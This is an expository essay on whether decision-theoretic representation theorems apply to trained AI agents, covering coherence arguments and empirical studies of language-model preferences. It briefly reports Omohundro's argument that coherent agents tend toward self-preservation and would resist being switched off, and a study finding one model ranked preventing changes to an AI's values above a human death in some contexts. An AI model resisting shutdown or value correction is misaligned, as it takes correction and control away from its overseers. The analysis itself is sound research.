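# Do the richness assumptions behind representation theorems hold for trained AI agents?

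## What a representation theorem proves and what it assumes

In decision theory, a representation theorem proves that numbers can describe any preferences that obey certain axioms. The best-known theorems use a probability for each way the world might be and a utility for each result the agent may care about. They show that an agent whose preferences obey the axioms chooses as if it multiplied each utility by its probability, added up the products for each option, and took the option with the largest sum, called its expected utility. Mathematicians, statisticians and economists worked out the classic versions between the 1920s and the 1960s, with human choosers in mind. Since about 2007, writers on AI safety have used the same theorems to predict how advanced AI systems will behave.

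Some of the axioms require consistency. An agent that prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, for instance, should not prefer water to tea. Others require a rich setting, with enough states, options and comparisons for the proof to work. A trained system could be perfectly consistent and still operate in a setting too poor for the theorem to apply.

### States, outcomes, acts and lotteries

In *The Role of Subjective Probability and Utility in Decision-Making* (1956), the philosopher Patrick Suppes used an example that can illustrate all the terms used here. A bread distributor must place the next day's order by ten in the evening. He can sell at most 700 loaves if it rains, because the grocers buy less, and 900 in fair weather. His profits are as follows.

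| | Order 700 | Order 800 | Order 900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | $21.00 | $19.00 | $17.00 |
| No rain | $21.00 | $24.00 | $26.50 |

Rain and no rain are the *states*, the ways the world might be. The profits are the *outcomes*. Each order is an *act*, an option that gives an outcome in each state. The order of 700 loaves is a *constant act*, because it brings $21 whatever the weather. Suppes also lets the distributor toss a coin that he believes is fair, and order 700 loaves on heads and 900 on tails. On a day when rain is certain, that toss is a *lottery*, an option that gives outcomes with stated probabilities, here $21 or $17 at even odds. The distributor's *preference relation* lists every pair of options in which the first is at least as good, to him, as the second. He strictly prefers one option to another when the relation holds in that direction only, and is indifferent when it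 holds both ways.

Suppose the distributor values dollars at face value and assigns rain the probability *r*. Then ordering 700 loaves is worth 21 to him, ordering 800 is worth 24 − 5*r*, and ordering 900 is worth 26.5 − 9.5*r*. He should order 900 if *r* is below 5/9, 800 if it is between 5/9 and 3/5, and 700 if it is above 3/5.

A representation theorem runs this calculation backwards, inferring probabilities and utilities from choices, but choices among only three options reveal very little. An observer who sees an order of 800 loaves might conclude that the distributor puts the chance of rain between 56 and 60 percent. But a distributor who puts it at 30 percent and dreads a low profit would order the same. If this second distributor assigns utilities of 0, 10, 12, 15 and 16 to the five profits, from $17 up to $26.50, ordering 800 has an expected utility of 13.5, against 12 for 700 and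 11.2 for 900. An observer needs more choices to tell the two distributors apart, which is why the theorems assume so many options.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published the proof of the simplest version in 1947. It takes probabilities as given, so the options are all lotteries. The theorem has four axioms, which Thornley and Hendrycks, in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), set out in substance as follows:

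- Completeness: for all lotteries X and Y, the agent ranks X at least as high as Y, or Y at least as high as X, or both.
- Transitivity: if the agent ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, it also ranks X at least as high as Z.
- Independence: if the agent strictly prefers X to Y, then for any Z and any probability *p* strictly between 0 and 1, it strictly prefers *p*X + (1 − *p*)Z to *p*Y + (1 − *p*)Z.
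- Continuity: if the agent strictly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some mixture of X and Z is strictly better than Y, and some other mixture of X and Z is strictly worse.

Here *p*X + (1 − *p*)Z means a gamble that yields X with probability *p* and Z otherwise. The theorem says that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function *u*, from outcomes to real numbers, such that the agent ranks lotteries by

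EU(L) = *p*₁*u*(*x*₁) + *p*₂*u*(*x*₂) + … + *p*ₙ*u*(*x*ₙ),

where lottery L gives outcome *x*ᵢ with probability *p*ᵢ. The function is unique up to its scale and zero point. Multiply every utility by the same positive number, or add the same constant to each, and the ranking stays as it was, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit order temperatures alike. It therefore means nothing to call one outcome "twice as good" as another. It does mean something to say that the step from A to B is twice the step from B to C.

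The proof for finitely many outcomes shows what the axioms are for. Completeness and transitivity put the outcomes in order from worst to best. The worst is assigned a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1 (if the agent is indifferent among all of them, there is nothing to prove). For any outcome *x* in between, continuity and the other axioms guarantee a probability *u*(*x*) such that the agent is indifferent between *x* for certain and a gamble that yields the best outcome with probability *u*(*x*) and the worst otherwise. Independence then allows every outcome in a lottery to be replaced by its matching gamble without changing the agent's ranking. After the replacement, lotteries differ only in their overall chance of yielding the best outcome. That chance is the lottery's expected utility, and the agent prefers lotteries in which it is higher.

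The theorem also relies on a large assumption that is not listed among the four. Its proof uses the agent's preferences over gambles at every probability between 0 and 1, which is a continuum of options. The words "for all lotteries" assume that the agent has all these preferences, but the distributor has only one coin.

Leonard Savage removed the need to take probabilities as given in 1954. As Pawitan and Lee explain in *On rereading Savage* (2021), he derived both a probability for the states and a utility for the outcomes from seven postulates about preferences among acts, but his derivation requires a very large set of acts, as well as states that the agent can divide as finely as it likes. Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann reached a similar result more simply in 1963 by letting an act yield a lottery in each state, as if a bet on a horse paid out in spins of a roulette wheel. The wheel's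 odds, which the theorem takes as known, provide the fine gradations, so a finite number of states is enough.

All of these results concern how an agent's choices can be described. A footnote in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* points out that the probabilities and utilities derived from Savage's axioms need not be the agent's actual beliefs and desires, and that another formula might fit the same choices and match the agent's psychology better. The footnote adds that inference to the best explanation still favors reading them as the agent's beliefs and desires, but this argument is not part of the theorem.

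### Rationality axioms and structural axioms

In 1956 Suppes presented a theorem with eleven axioms, which he divided into two kinds. This distinction is central to the discussion here. Some are "pure" rationality axioms, which any reflective person should satisfy. For example, preferences must be complete and transitive, and a mixture of acts that does better in every state must be better overall. The others are structure axioms, most of which require something to exist. One requires every constant act to be available. Another requires, for any two acts, a third that is at least as good as either in every state. The strongest, A.11, requires that for any two acts there be an act whose outcome in each state is halfway between theirs in utility.

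The bread distributor's choices do not satisfy A.11, again valuing dollars at face value. The axiom requires an act halfway between ordering 700 and ordering 900, which would bring $19 in rain and $23.75 in fair weather. Ordering 800 comes close, but it brings $19 and $24. Even if a supplier created the missing option, A.11 would require another act halfway between that option and ordering 700, then another between those two, and so on without end. Suppes observes that if the agent strictly prefers one act to another, A.11 and some of the other axioms imply an infinite number of acts, whereas the distributor has three. "I for one am reluctant to call the distributor irrational," Suppes wrote, and he concluded that the theory does not apply to the distributor's situation.

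By the same standard, Suppes found two structure axioms among Savage's seven. One only excludes an agent that is indifferent to everything. The other is more powerful and requires the states to be endlessly divisible.

Four years later, in *Some Open Problems in the Foundations of Subjective Probability* (1960), Suppes proposed a test that made the distinction more exact. An axiom is one of pure rationality if, whenever it holds of a set of options, it still holds after some of them are deleted. Transitivity passes because removing an act from a transitive ranking leaves the rest transitive. A.11 fails because the deleted act may be the halfway point that the axiom requires between two others. The test also identifies structural axioms that do not assert existence. For example, Suppes and Donald Davidson had once assumed that all outcomes are equally spaced in utility. Outcomes at 0, 1, 2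 and 3 satisfy that assumption, but removing the outcome at 1 leaves unequal gaps.

A representation theorem proves that the numbers exist if the axioms hold. When a structural axiom is false of the agent's situation, the theorem implies nothing about the agent. The distributor may be maximizing expected profit exactly, or he may be following a habit he learned from a previous owner. If he gives rain a probability of 30 percent and values every dollar equally, he will order 900 loaves every time, and this maximizes expected utility even though A.11 is false. The theorem can't be used to determine which explanation is right, and it doesn't show that he is inconsistent under either.

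Completeness and continuity fit the division less well. Suppes counted completeness as a rationality axiom, and it passes his deletion test, since options that were all comparable remain comparable when some are removed. But completeness also requires that a judgment exist for every pair of options, and an agent that lacks some of these judgments need not have contradicted itself. Completeness differs from A.11 because any two real numbers are ordered, so an agent with a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function *must* have complete preferences, whereas it can lack a halfway act. Incomplete preferences therefore rule out such a utility function without showing any fault in the agent. Much the same is true of continuity, and Suppes classified a related axiom in his own system as a rationality axiom when A.11 is present and a structure axiom when it is absent. Whatever we call them, both completeness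 and continuity belong with the richness assumptions when we ask what a trained system satisfies.

### The argument that capable AI will maximize expected utility

The theorems entered discussions of AI through an argument about wasted resources. In a 2007 Singularity Summit talk, *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, Steve Omohundro conceded that it is hard to show that a system with a complicated history will obey any particular list of axioms, but he thought it easier to show that the system loses resources by disobeying them. He called a preference pattern a vulnerability if it uses up space, time, matter or free energy with no benefit from the system's own point of view. For example, a system that prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley will use fuel driving in a circle and end up where it started. Omohundro described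 similar losses for bets with known odds (roulette) and unknown odds (a horse race). He argued that a system able to redesign itself would look for such vulnerabilities and remove them, and that once none remained it would have to behave as a "rational economic agent", with a probability distribution and a utility function.

Omohundro used this conclusion to derive tendencies toward efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity in systems with almost any goal. On this account, even a chess program would resist being switched off. In the abstract of a later paper, *The basic AI drives* (2008), Omohundro makes the stronger claim that self-improving systems will come to represent their goals as economic utility functions.

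Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the argument its best-known form in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). His central example is a hospital administrator with $100 million to spend who wants only to save as many lives as possible. If no single price per life fits the administrator's decisions, he could save more lives by reallocating the same money. So an administrator who wastes nothing acts *as if* lives had a consistent price, even if the idea of such a price offends him. Yudkowsky extends the argument to everything an agent wants, and then to uncertain prospects. He concludes that an agent that never follows a dominated strategy, meaning one that some alternative beats by the agent's own standards, will look from outside as if it has probabilities and utilities.

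Thornley and Hendrycks compress the argument into three steps. First, there are theorems which state that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximizing expected utility. Second, sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not pursue dominated strategies. Third, such agents can therefore be represented as maximizing expected utility. Thornley and Hendrycks reject the first step, saying that no such theorem exists. Neither the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem nor Savage's mentions dominated strategies. They add that Omohundro's derivation leaves out completeness and continuity. Yudkowsky had been fairly open about this in a footnote to his essay, where he describes its contents as "intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist" and denies that they are proofs.

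In a reply to the post, Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, objected that every theorem has antecedents and that nobody lists them all when putting mathematics into English. He offered a small theorem as an example. It starts from a function that gives the amount an agent would pay to move from any possible world to any other, and shows that an agent immune to money pumps (sequences of trades that are certain to leave it worse off) cannot have circular preferences. The theorem doesn't list completeness as an axiom because the function already assumes it by having a price for every pair. The two sides eventually agreed on the mathematics but not on whether anybody had made a serious error. The content of the definitions still matters a great deal for a trained system, because somebody has to check whether the system has a price for every pair.

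The argument relies on structural axioms in several places, and the hospital example shows one of them. Suppose the administrator accepts every option that costs less than $500,000 per life and rejects every option above $600,000, and nothing on the list falls between. Yudkowsky says that a price of $510,000 then fits the behavior as well as a price of $590,000. He also concedes that the neat version of the result holds only for options that are small or "granular enough". Avoiding waste therefore determines only a range of prices when the list is sparse, and getting a single price requires options of every size.

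Deriving probabilities requires more. To assign a number to the agent's belief that a certain horse will win, someone must be able to attach any payoffs to the horses and offer the agent the resulting bets. The roulette case also requires a roulette wheel. Moreover, an agent can avoid driving in circles and still lack a complete ordering. This happens if it has no preference between Berkeley and Palo Alto, and a small bribe to choose one wouldn't create a preference.

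Omohundro's answer to where so many options might come from is that self-improving systems "will proactively consider all possibilities". He contrasts them with animals, which he says evolution makes rational "only in the situations that actually occur". His example is a bird that mistook its reflection in a car's bumper for a rival and flew at it for hours, then returned every day for a month. Shiny bumpers were not among the situations in which its species evolved. His claim about self-improving systems plays the role of a structural axiom, because it supplies the unlimited range of choices over which the system becomes consistent. But a policy produced by ordinary training is more like the bird. Training corrects its behavior on the inputs it receives, and losses it would suffer in choices it never meets don't directly affect what it learns. Consistency may still spread to new cases, as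 many learned habits do, but that claim needs its own evidence.

AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) draws a weaker conclusion that is easier to defend. It denies that the arguments show that advanced AI must obey the axioms or have goals, but holds that they suggest some pressure toward coherence in a system that is already minimally goal-directed. This seems about right as a reading of the cost argument. But pressure toward coherence doesn't supply the missing options, and without them there may be no unique utility function for the pressure to lead to.

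### Two trained systems and seven assumptions

Two simple systems make good test cases because one has very few options and the other seems to have unlimited options. The first moves about a square grid of 25 cells. Its *policy*, the learned rule that gives its action or its probabilities over actions for each input, selects one of four moves (up, down, left or right) in each cell. If the policy always selects the same move in the same cell, it can be written as a table with 25 entries. The number of possible tables is finite, at 4²⁵ or about 1.1 quadrillion. Reinforcement learning researchers would call the agent's current cell its "state". In decision theory, a state is something the agent may be uncertain about, so if the agent sees its own cell, knows the layout and always moves in the direction it selects, there is only one state. If a reward lies in one of two corners and the agent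 cannot see which, there are two states.

The second system is a language-model agent that reads descriptions of two or more options and picks one. For example, someone might ask it whether to release a software update tonight, with a 5 percent chance of an outage, or wait until Monday. Anyone can add an option by typing a sentence, which can describe a coin toss, a horse race, or an act that nobody could carry out. This seems to provide the rich set of options that the theorems assume, but it is less clear whether an answer to a description counts as a preference between the things described.

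To get from either policy to probabilities and utilities, one has to assume some or all of the following, depending on the theorem:

- Some fact about the policy settles which of two options the system prefers.
- The states divide without limit, into events as improbable as the proof requires.
- An option exists for every way of pairing states with outcomes, constant acts included.
- Random devices are available whose results have nothing to do with the state of the world.
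- For any two options, the system prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- No outcome is so good or so bad that even the smallest chance of it outweighs everything else.
- In theorems about accurate belief, the system has numerical degrees of belief, and a strictly proper score (one by which each probability function expects itself, and only itself, to do best) measures their accuracy.

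## How preferences are read off a trained policy

A representation theorem starts from a preference relation, but training produces a policy. Neither the grid system's table of moves nor a language model's probabilities for the next piece of text include a ranking of options, so an analyst has to construct one, and the result depends partly on the analyst's method.

### From outputs to "prefers"

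Suppose the grid system's table lists "up" for some cell. An analyst could take this as a preference for moving up over the other three moves, for the cell above over the other neighboring cells, or for the corner where the path eventually ends. On any of these readings, the entry gives only a first choice. It doesn't rank the other three moves, and nobody can ask the system to rank them, because the only input it accepts is a cell.

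An analyst can ask a language model to compare any two options. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, did this on a large scale with 23 models. They chose 500 sentences as the options, including "You receive a kayak" and one about an asteroid devastating the Earth. Using a fixed prompt, they gave the model pairs of these sentences, asked which of the two states of the world it would prefer, and told it to respond with only "A" or "B". In most experiments they posed each prompt ten times. They also swapped the two options and pooled the answers from both orders. They took the pooled share of answers in favor of an option as the probability that the model prefers it.

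Each step adds something that isn't in the policy. The list of sentences determines which comparisons exist, and some sentences, such as one about owning a kayak, have no obvious meaning for a language model. Requiring an answer of "A" or "B" rules out answers such as "neither" or "it depends", so the model gives a verdict on every pair whether or not it would otherwise have given one. Pooling the two orders cancels a constant tendency to favor the first option, but it also hides that tendency. After pooling, a model ends up at 50 percent on a pair if it always answers "A", if it picks at random, or if the two options are equally good for it. An analyst who labels 50 percent "indifferent" treats all three cases alike. The figure also can't distinguish indifference from a preferential gap.

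### Output probabilities as random utilities

People also answer the same question differently on different days. Economists often describe this with a *random utility model*, in which each option has a fixed utility plus a random disturbance that changes from one choice to the next. The person picks the option with the highest total. A commuter who usually takes the train will sometimes drive, and the share of driving days indicates how close the two options are in utility.

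The last step of a language model's computation has the same form. For each token in its vocabulary (a word or part of a word), the model computes a score called a logit. It then draws a token at random, giving token *i* the probability

P(*i*) = exp(*u*ᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(*u*ⱼ/τ),

where *u*ᵢ is the token's logit and τ is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the draw is. If the logits of "A" and "B" are 2 and 1 and everything else is negligible, the model answers "A" 73 percent of the time at temperature 1. At temperature 2 the figure is 62 percent, at one half it is 88 percent, and near zero the model always answers "A".

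Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, prove that this rule is a random utility model. It is equivalent to adding an independent disturbance τεᵢ to each logit, where εᵢ comes from the Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right), and choosing the token with the highest total. To derive the formula above, they hold token *i*'s disturbance fixed, multiply the probabilities that each other token has a lower total, and average over all values of the disturbance. The logits are the model's fixed utilities. Economists have to estimate these from choices when they study people, but can read them directly from an open-weight model, whose internal computations anyone can inspect.

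The equivalence holds for any logits, so it can't by itself show that a model has preferences. After the words "The capital of France is", the logit for "Paris" will be far above the logit for "Rome", and the same algebra gives "Paris" the higher utility, but nobody would conclude that the model prefers Paris. Buchanan and Foster say explicitly that consistency doesn't follow from the architecture. Within one prompt, the ranking must be transitive because it orders the options by their logits. Whether an option keeps the same utility across prompts, for example when its label changes from A to B, is an open question.

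Random utility can also measure distances between utilities. If a model picks *x* over *y* 60 percent of the time and *x* over *z* 95 percent of the time, the analyst places *z* further below *x*. Von Neumann and Morgenstern derived such distances from choices between gambles instead. The two scales, one based on how often the model's choices vary and the other on which risks it accepts, need not agree. If a model always made the same choice from each pair, its choice frequencies would reveal only an order, but its choices between gambles could still reveal a full utility function.

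### A utility function for 500 outcomes

Mazeika and colleagues used an older random utility model, in which each outcome's utility follows a normal distribution with its own mean μ and variance σ². The probability that the model picks *x* over *y* is then

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means differ by 1 and each variance is one half, *x* wins 84 percent of the time. The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, so the researchers queried only some of them, concentrating on pairs whose fitted utilities were close. They then checked how well the fitted utilities predicted the model's other choices.

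The predictions improved steadily with model size. Preference cycles also became rarer, falling below 1 percent of sampled triples in the largest models. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven newer models and four kinds of outcome, and its fitted utilities predicted 94 percent of held-out choices on average. This is good evidence that forced choices in a fixed format have a lot of structure. The evidence for completeness is weaker because Mazeika and colleagues use a model's decisiveness as a proxy for it, and an agent that is indifferent among all 500 outcomes has complete preferences but is not decisive at all.

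Their tests on lotteries matter more for the theorems because they compare the two scales. The researchers treated a lottery, such as a 50 percent chance of $100 and otherwise nothing, as an option, fitted a utility to it from the model's choices, and compared that with the probability-weighted average utility of its outcomes. The gap shrank as models grew, both when the prompt gave the probabilities and when the model had to supply its own, as with "A Democrat wins the U.S. presidency in 2028", where the outcomes were wins by individual candidates. So in larger models the scale based on wavering comes closer to one that could serve as a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, at least for the lotteries tested.

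It is less clear how well the fitted utilities apply outside the format. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named their highest-utility option a little over 60 percent of the time. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* reports a gap between elicited utilities and behavior. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) had models choose among actions with uncertain results and found that preferences inferred from those choices described the models' actions much better than the models' stated preferences did.

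The most widely quoted result of *Utility Engineering* is that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. To get this number, the researchers fitted a curve *a* ln N + *b* to the utility of saving N lives in each country, then calculated how many lives in one country have the same utility as a given number in the other. This exchange rate depends exponentially on the utilities, so a fairly small change in utility can halve it. With *a* = 0.5, for instance, a difference of 1.15 between the two values of *b* gives a rate of about 10 to 1, and a difference of 0.8 gives about 5 to 1.

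Mazeika and colleagues tested whether the utilities were stable. They translated the prompts into seven languages, introduced typing errors, relabeled the options and inserted long software logs, and the fitted utilities hardly changed. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) object that none of this changes the model's task. They put the same kind of choice inside a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and compared the results with those from the bare question. Five models each made 122,500 choices among 50 outcomes and could reason briefly before answering.

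The order of the outcomes was broadly similar across contexts, with an average rank correlation of 0.96. But about 61 percent of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts, and for the median pair of outcomes the largest exchange rate was 2.47 times the smallest. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing one human death for six of seven world regions when writing a school essay, for two regions when writing a video script, and for none in the other contexts. Some of the variation in exchange rates must be noise, since the largest of five estimates will exceed the smallest even if nothing has changed. But noise is unlikely to explain all of it, because in a companion experiment that ranked countries, changing the context produced significant differences in 37 percent of comparisons for one model, against 10 percent for paraphrasing.

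The model's preferences may stay fixed while only its guess about what the user wants to say changes. Trhlik and colleagues leave this open. Either way, anyone who wants a single utility function has to decide which context counts, and their results suggest that the bare question isn't a neutral baseline, since it was the second most divergent of the five.

A related problem arises when a model judges on someone else's behalf. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked models what a person would pay for various items. If the answers were consistent, the difference between two such prices would equal the payment that would make the person indifferent to swapping one item for the other. They concluded that no single utility function faithfully summarizes the answers.

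### Identical options and irrelevant additions

Buchanan and Foster used simpler options, which makes inconsistencies easier to locate. Each option is a financial portfolio with an expected return between 2 and 18 percent and a standard deviation between 10 and 55 percent. Twelve models chose between portfolios with a single token and no prior reasoning. The researchers read the logits of seven open-weight models and sampled repeated answers from most of the five proprietary ones. They scored six properties from 0 to 1:

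- Completeness: the share of probability that goes to the permitted labels.
- Reflexivity: whether a portfolio offered against itself gets equal probability under both labels.
- Monotonicity: whether the model favors a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk.
- Transitivity: whether choices among three portfolios form an order.
- Continuity: whether the preference passes through indifference as one portfolio gradually changes from worse than another to better.
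- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: whether the odds between two portfolios stay the same when a third, worse than both, joins the menu.

Some of these scores measure less than their names suggest. A model that chose between "A" and "B" at random would score a perfect 1 on completeness. Continuity here concerns gradual changes in a portfolio, whereas the von Neumann–Morgenstern axiom concerns changes in probability. The last property also differs from their independence axiom, which is about mixing lotteries.

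All twelve models scored 1.000 on monotonicity and continuity. The other scores were as follows.

| Model | Completeness | Reflexivity | Transitivity | Irrelevant alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 (14B) | 1.000 | 0.001 | 0.983 | 0.322 |
| Qwen 3 (8B) | 1.000 | 0.014 | 0.957 | 0.644 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.968 | 0.122 |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 1.000 | 0.088 | 0.994 | 0.824 |
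| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.996 | 0.797 | 0.986 | 0.327 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.902 | 0.836 | 0.994 | 0.920 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.758 | 0.269 | 1.000 | 0.763 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.970 | 0.072 | 0.857 | 0.498 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.964 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.503 |
| GPT-4o | 0.998 | 0.009 | 1.000 | 0.301 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 1.000 | 0.008 | 1.000 | 0.586 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.987 | 0.802 |

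(The paper's text gives 0.957 as the lowest transitivity score, which conflicts with its own figure for Claude 4.5 Haiku.)

Identical options are a problem because the logits measure the model's preference between labels rather than portfolios. When both labels stand for the same portfolio, any tendency to pick the first or second position determines the answer. GPT-4o's score of 0.009 corresponds to giving one label about 99.5 percent of the probability.

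An added option causes trouble for a different reason. It changes the prompt, so the model recomputes every logit. The formula makes the odds between "A" and "B" depend only on their two logits, so a third option could not affect those odds if the two logits stayed the same. On a single menu, a score of 0.122 means that the odds changed by a factor of about 15, and a score of 0.920 means a change of about 17 percent. Buchanan and Foster suggest that sensitivity to position underlies both failures. The two failures seem only loosely linked, though, since Gemma 2 does well on identical options and badly on added ones, while Gemini does the reverse.

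The paper's main text plays down the position effect, saying it appears only when the portfolios are identical and the choice has no consequences. An appendix contradicts this with counts of how often the seven open-weight models picked the same position after the two portfolios were swapped. This never happened in 1,260 comparisons where one portfolio was better on both risk and return, but it happened in 14 percent of comparisons that traded risk against return and in 42 percent of those where the fitted utilities were equal.

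Buchanan and Foster also corrected for position before calculating the high transitivity scores, so those scores need the same care. Suppose a portfolio's merits add 1 to the log-odds in its favor and being listed first adds 1.5. The log-odds then favor the portfolio by 2.5 when it is listed first and the other option by 0.5 when it is listed second. Averaging the two results gives a preference of strength 1 for the portfolio, although the model chose whichever option came first. The corrected score may well capture something real about how the model processes the options, but it doesn't describe what the model would do for a client.

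When one option is much better than another, any sensible method of reading preferences gives the same answer. The position of the options and the wording of the question matter most when the agent considers the options almost equally good. This is a problem for the von Neumann–Morgenstern proof, which assigns an outcome its utility by finding the exact gamble that the agent considers equally good.

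Buchanan and Foster's estimates of risk aversion illustrate this. They fitted each model with the utility μ − β(σ² + μ²), where μ is the return in percent, σ the standard deviation and β the aversion to risk. Every model came out risk averse, but for Llama 3.1 (8B), β was 0.0091 with the standard prompt, 0.0058 with a reworded one and 0.0002 when the same figures appeared in a compact table. An agent with this utility prefers an 8 percent return with a deviation of 20 to a 12 percent return with a deviation of 40 if β is above about 0.0031. These estimates imply that Llama would take the safer portfolio under the first two prompts and the riskier one under the third. Asking models to reason first didn't remove position bias either. In all four models that the researchers tested this way, the estimated bias grew, and in one it also changed direction.

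### Tests of transitivity

Transitivity is a yes-or-no property of preferences, so testing it on a system that answers at random requires a rule for turning frequencies into preferences. Under the obvious rule, the system prefers whatever it picks more than half the time. This rule can produce a cycle even when every answer comes from a transitive ranking. Suppose a system draws one of three rankings with equal probability for each question: *x* above *y* above *z*, *y* above *z* above *x*, or *z* above *x* above *y*. Two of the three put *x* above *y*, two put *y* above *z*, and two put *z* above *x*, so the majority choices form a cycle. Researchers therefore use two standards. *Weak stochastic transitivity* requires the majority choices to form an order, and a *mixture model* requires that random draws from transitive rankings could produce the frequencies. A system can meet either standard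 without meeting the other.

*Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025) applied both to ten Llama 2 and Llama 3 models. The options were sets of five gambles from experiments with people, such as a 7/24 chance of $5.00 against an 8/24 chance of $4.75. The prompts displayed the numbers in six formats, and the models made 60,000 choices in total. Only 11 of 600 statistical tests gave substantial evidence of a violation, ten of them against the mixture model. All 11 involved versions fine-tuned for chat or for following instructions, and seven came from Llama 3 8B Instruct. Six of the 11 occurred when the prompt gave chances as percentages and prizes with a dollar sign.

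A model could satisfy both standards without having any preferences among the gambles. Song and colleagues pooled the two orders in which each pair appeared, so a model that always took the first gamble would show an even split on every pair, which satisfies both. The base models, which had no such fine-tuning, fitted the mixture model best, but a model with no preferences among the gambles could produce the same pattern.

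In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) showed five models pairs of short descriptions of wrongdoing, each violating one of seven moral principles, and asked which was worse. They used six sets of descriptions, each presented in two orders, which made 60 sets of choices across the five models. With reasoning switched off, they read the probability of each answer from the first token. They tested each set of choices separately instead of pooling them.

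Majority choices formed an order in 36 of the 60 sets. Only 13 fitted the mixture model, and only 8 met a stricter standard, which requires the AI model to follow a single order with at least 90 percent probability on every pair. GPT-5.2's choices formed an order most often, in 10 of its 12 sets. Reversing the presentation sequence changed the ranking or the violations in 26 of 30 cases. In one case, Grok ranked physical harm as most serious in one sequence and second-least serious in the other.

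When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models met both standards, with nearly the same ranking of principles. Gemini's average fitted the mixture model although none of its individual sets did. As an extreme example of how this can happen, suppose a model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x* in one presentation, and the exact opposite in another. The average is an even split on all three pairs, which meets both standards. Averaging can also create a violation of weak stochastic transitivity. The averaged result therefore doesn't show whether the model has an order in any particular setting.

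The two studies differ in pooling, but also in subject and models, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of pooling. Neither study shows what models do after reasoning at length. Wasson and colleagues point out that first-token probabilities sometimes don't match the answer a model gives after elaborating.

### Reward functions and the policy's own choices

This measurement is still necessary for a system trained by reinforcement learning, because the policy is a separate object from the reward function. The reward function assigns a number to everything the system can do, so any two options can be compared and the resulting ranking is transitive, but preferences read off the policy may not have these properties.

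Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly when a reward function can express a goal. The hypothesis in their title, which comes from the computer scientist Richard Sutton, holds that we can think of all goals as maximizing the expected sum of a single numerical reward. They describe a goal as a preference relation over probability distributions of histories, where a history is a finite sequence of observations and actions. The relation must satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms (completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity) and a fifth, which they call temporal γ-indifference. Write *t*·A for the step *t* followed by A. The fifth axiom requires indifference between two mixtures:

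1/(1 + γ) (*t*·A) + γ/(1 + γ) B ~ 1/(1 + γ) (*t*·B) + γ/(1 + γ) A.

When γ is 1, the axiom means that an even chance of "*t* then A" or "B" is as good as an even chance of "*t* then B" or "A". The five axioms hold if and only if there is a reward *r* for each step such that the utility of *t*·*h* is *r*(*t*) + γ*u*(*h*), where γ is a discount that may depend on the step. This formula satisfies the axiom because both sides equal (*r*(*t*) + γ*u*(A) + γ*u*(B))/(1 + γ).

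Some reasonable goals violate the fifth axiom. Suppose a designer wants a robot to open a door, and the robot's observations don't show whether it has the key. Here *t* is picking up the key, A is trying the door and B is doing nothing. If the robot has an even chance of either picking up the key and then trying the door, or doing nothing, it has a 50 percent chance of success. If it has an even chance of either picking up the key and then doing nothing, or trying the door without the key, it has no chance of success.

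The theorem concerns the goal that a designer wants to express. If the designer's preferences obey the axioms, a suitable reward exists, but training on this reward may not produce a policy whose own choices obey the axioms. Suppose the grid system always starts in one corner during training and learns to follow the edge to a reward in the opposite corner. If training never visits the middle of the grid, the policy's entries for those cells can be anything. One cell might have "right" and its neighbor "left", so a system placed there would shuttle between them forever. The reward function ranks reaching the corner above shuttling, but the policy's behavior in those cells doesn't reflect this because training never corrected it. Even where the policy is optimal, its choices don't reveal a preference between two histories that the grid never offers as alternatives.

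Language models add a further gap, because the reward typically applies to the text of a response rather than to the options the response is about. Mazeika and colleagues warn against confusing a reward model trained on human feedback with a language model's own values. If a grader slightly favors the first-listed portfolio whenever two are close, a policy that maximizes this reward perfectly will choose whichever of the two is listed first. Its choices between portfolios are then inconsistent, even though its choices between responses are entirely consistent.

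Buchanan and Foster's fine-tuning experiment comes close to a direct test, although it used target odds instead of a reward. They trained Llama 3.1 (8B) to match the odds implied by a utility function with β = 0.0045, which gives the model more information per example than a single reward would. After training, the estimated β on new menus was 0.0046, close to the target. But a version trained mainly to match those odds scored only 0.587 on independence of irrelevant alternatives, even though the utility function it was learning satisfies this property. Adding penalties for this and other inconsistencies raised the score to 0.800, while the transitivity score fell from 0.999 to 0.958.

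## States that can be divided without limit

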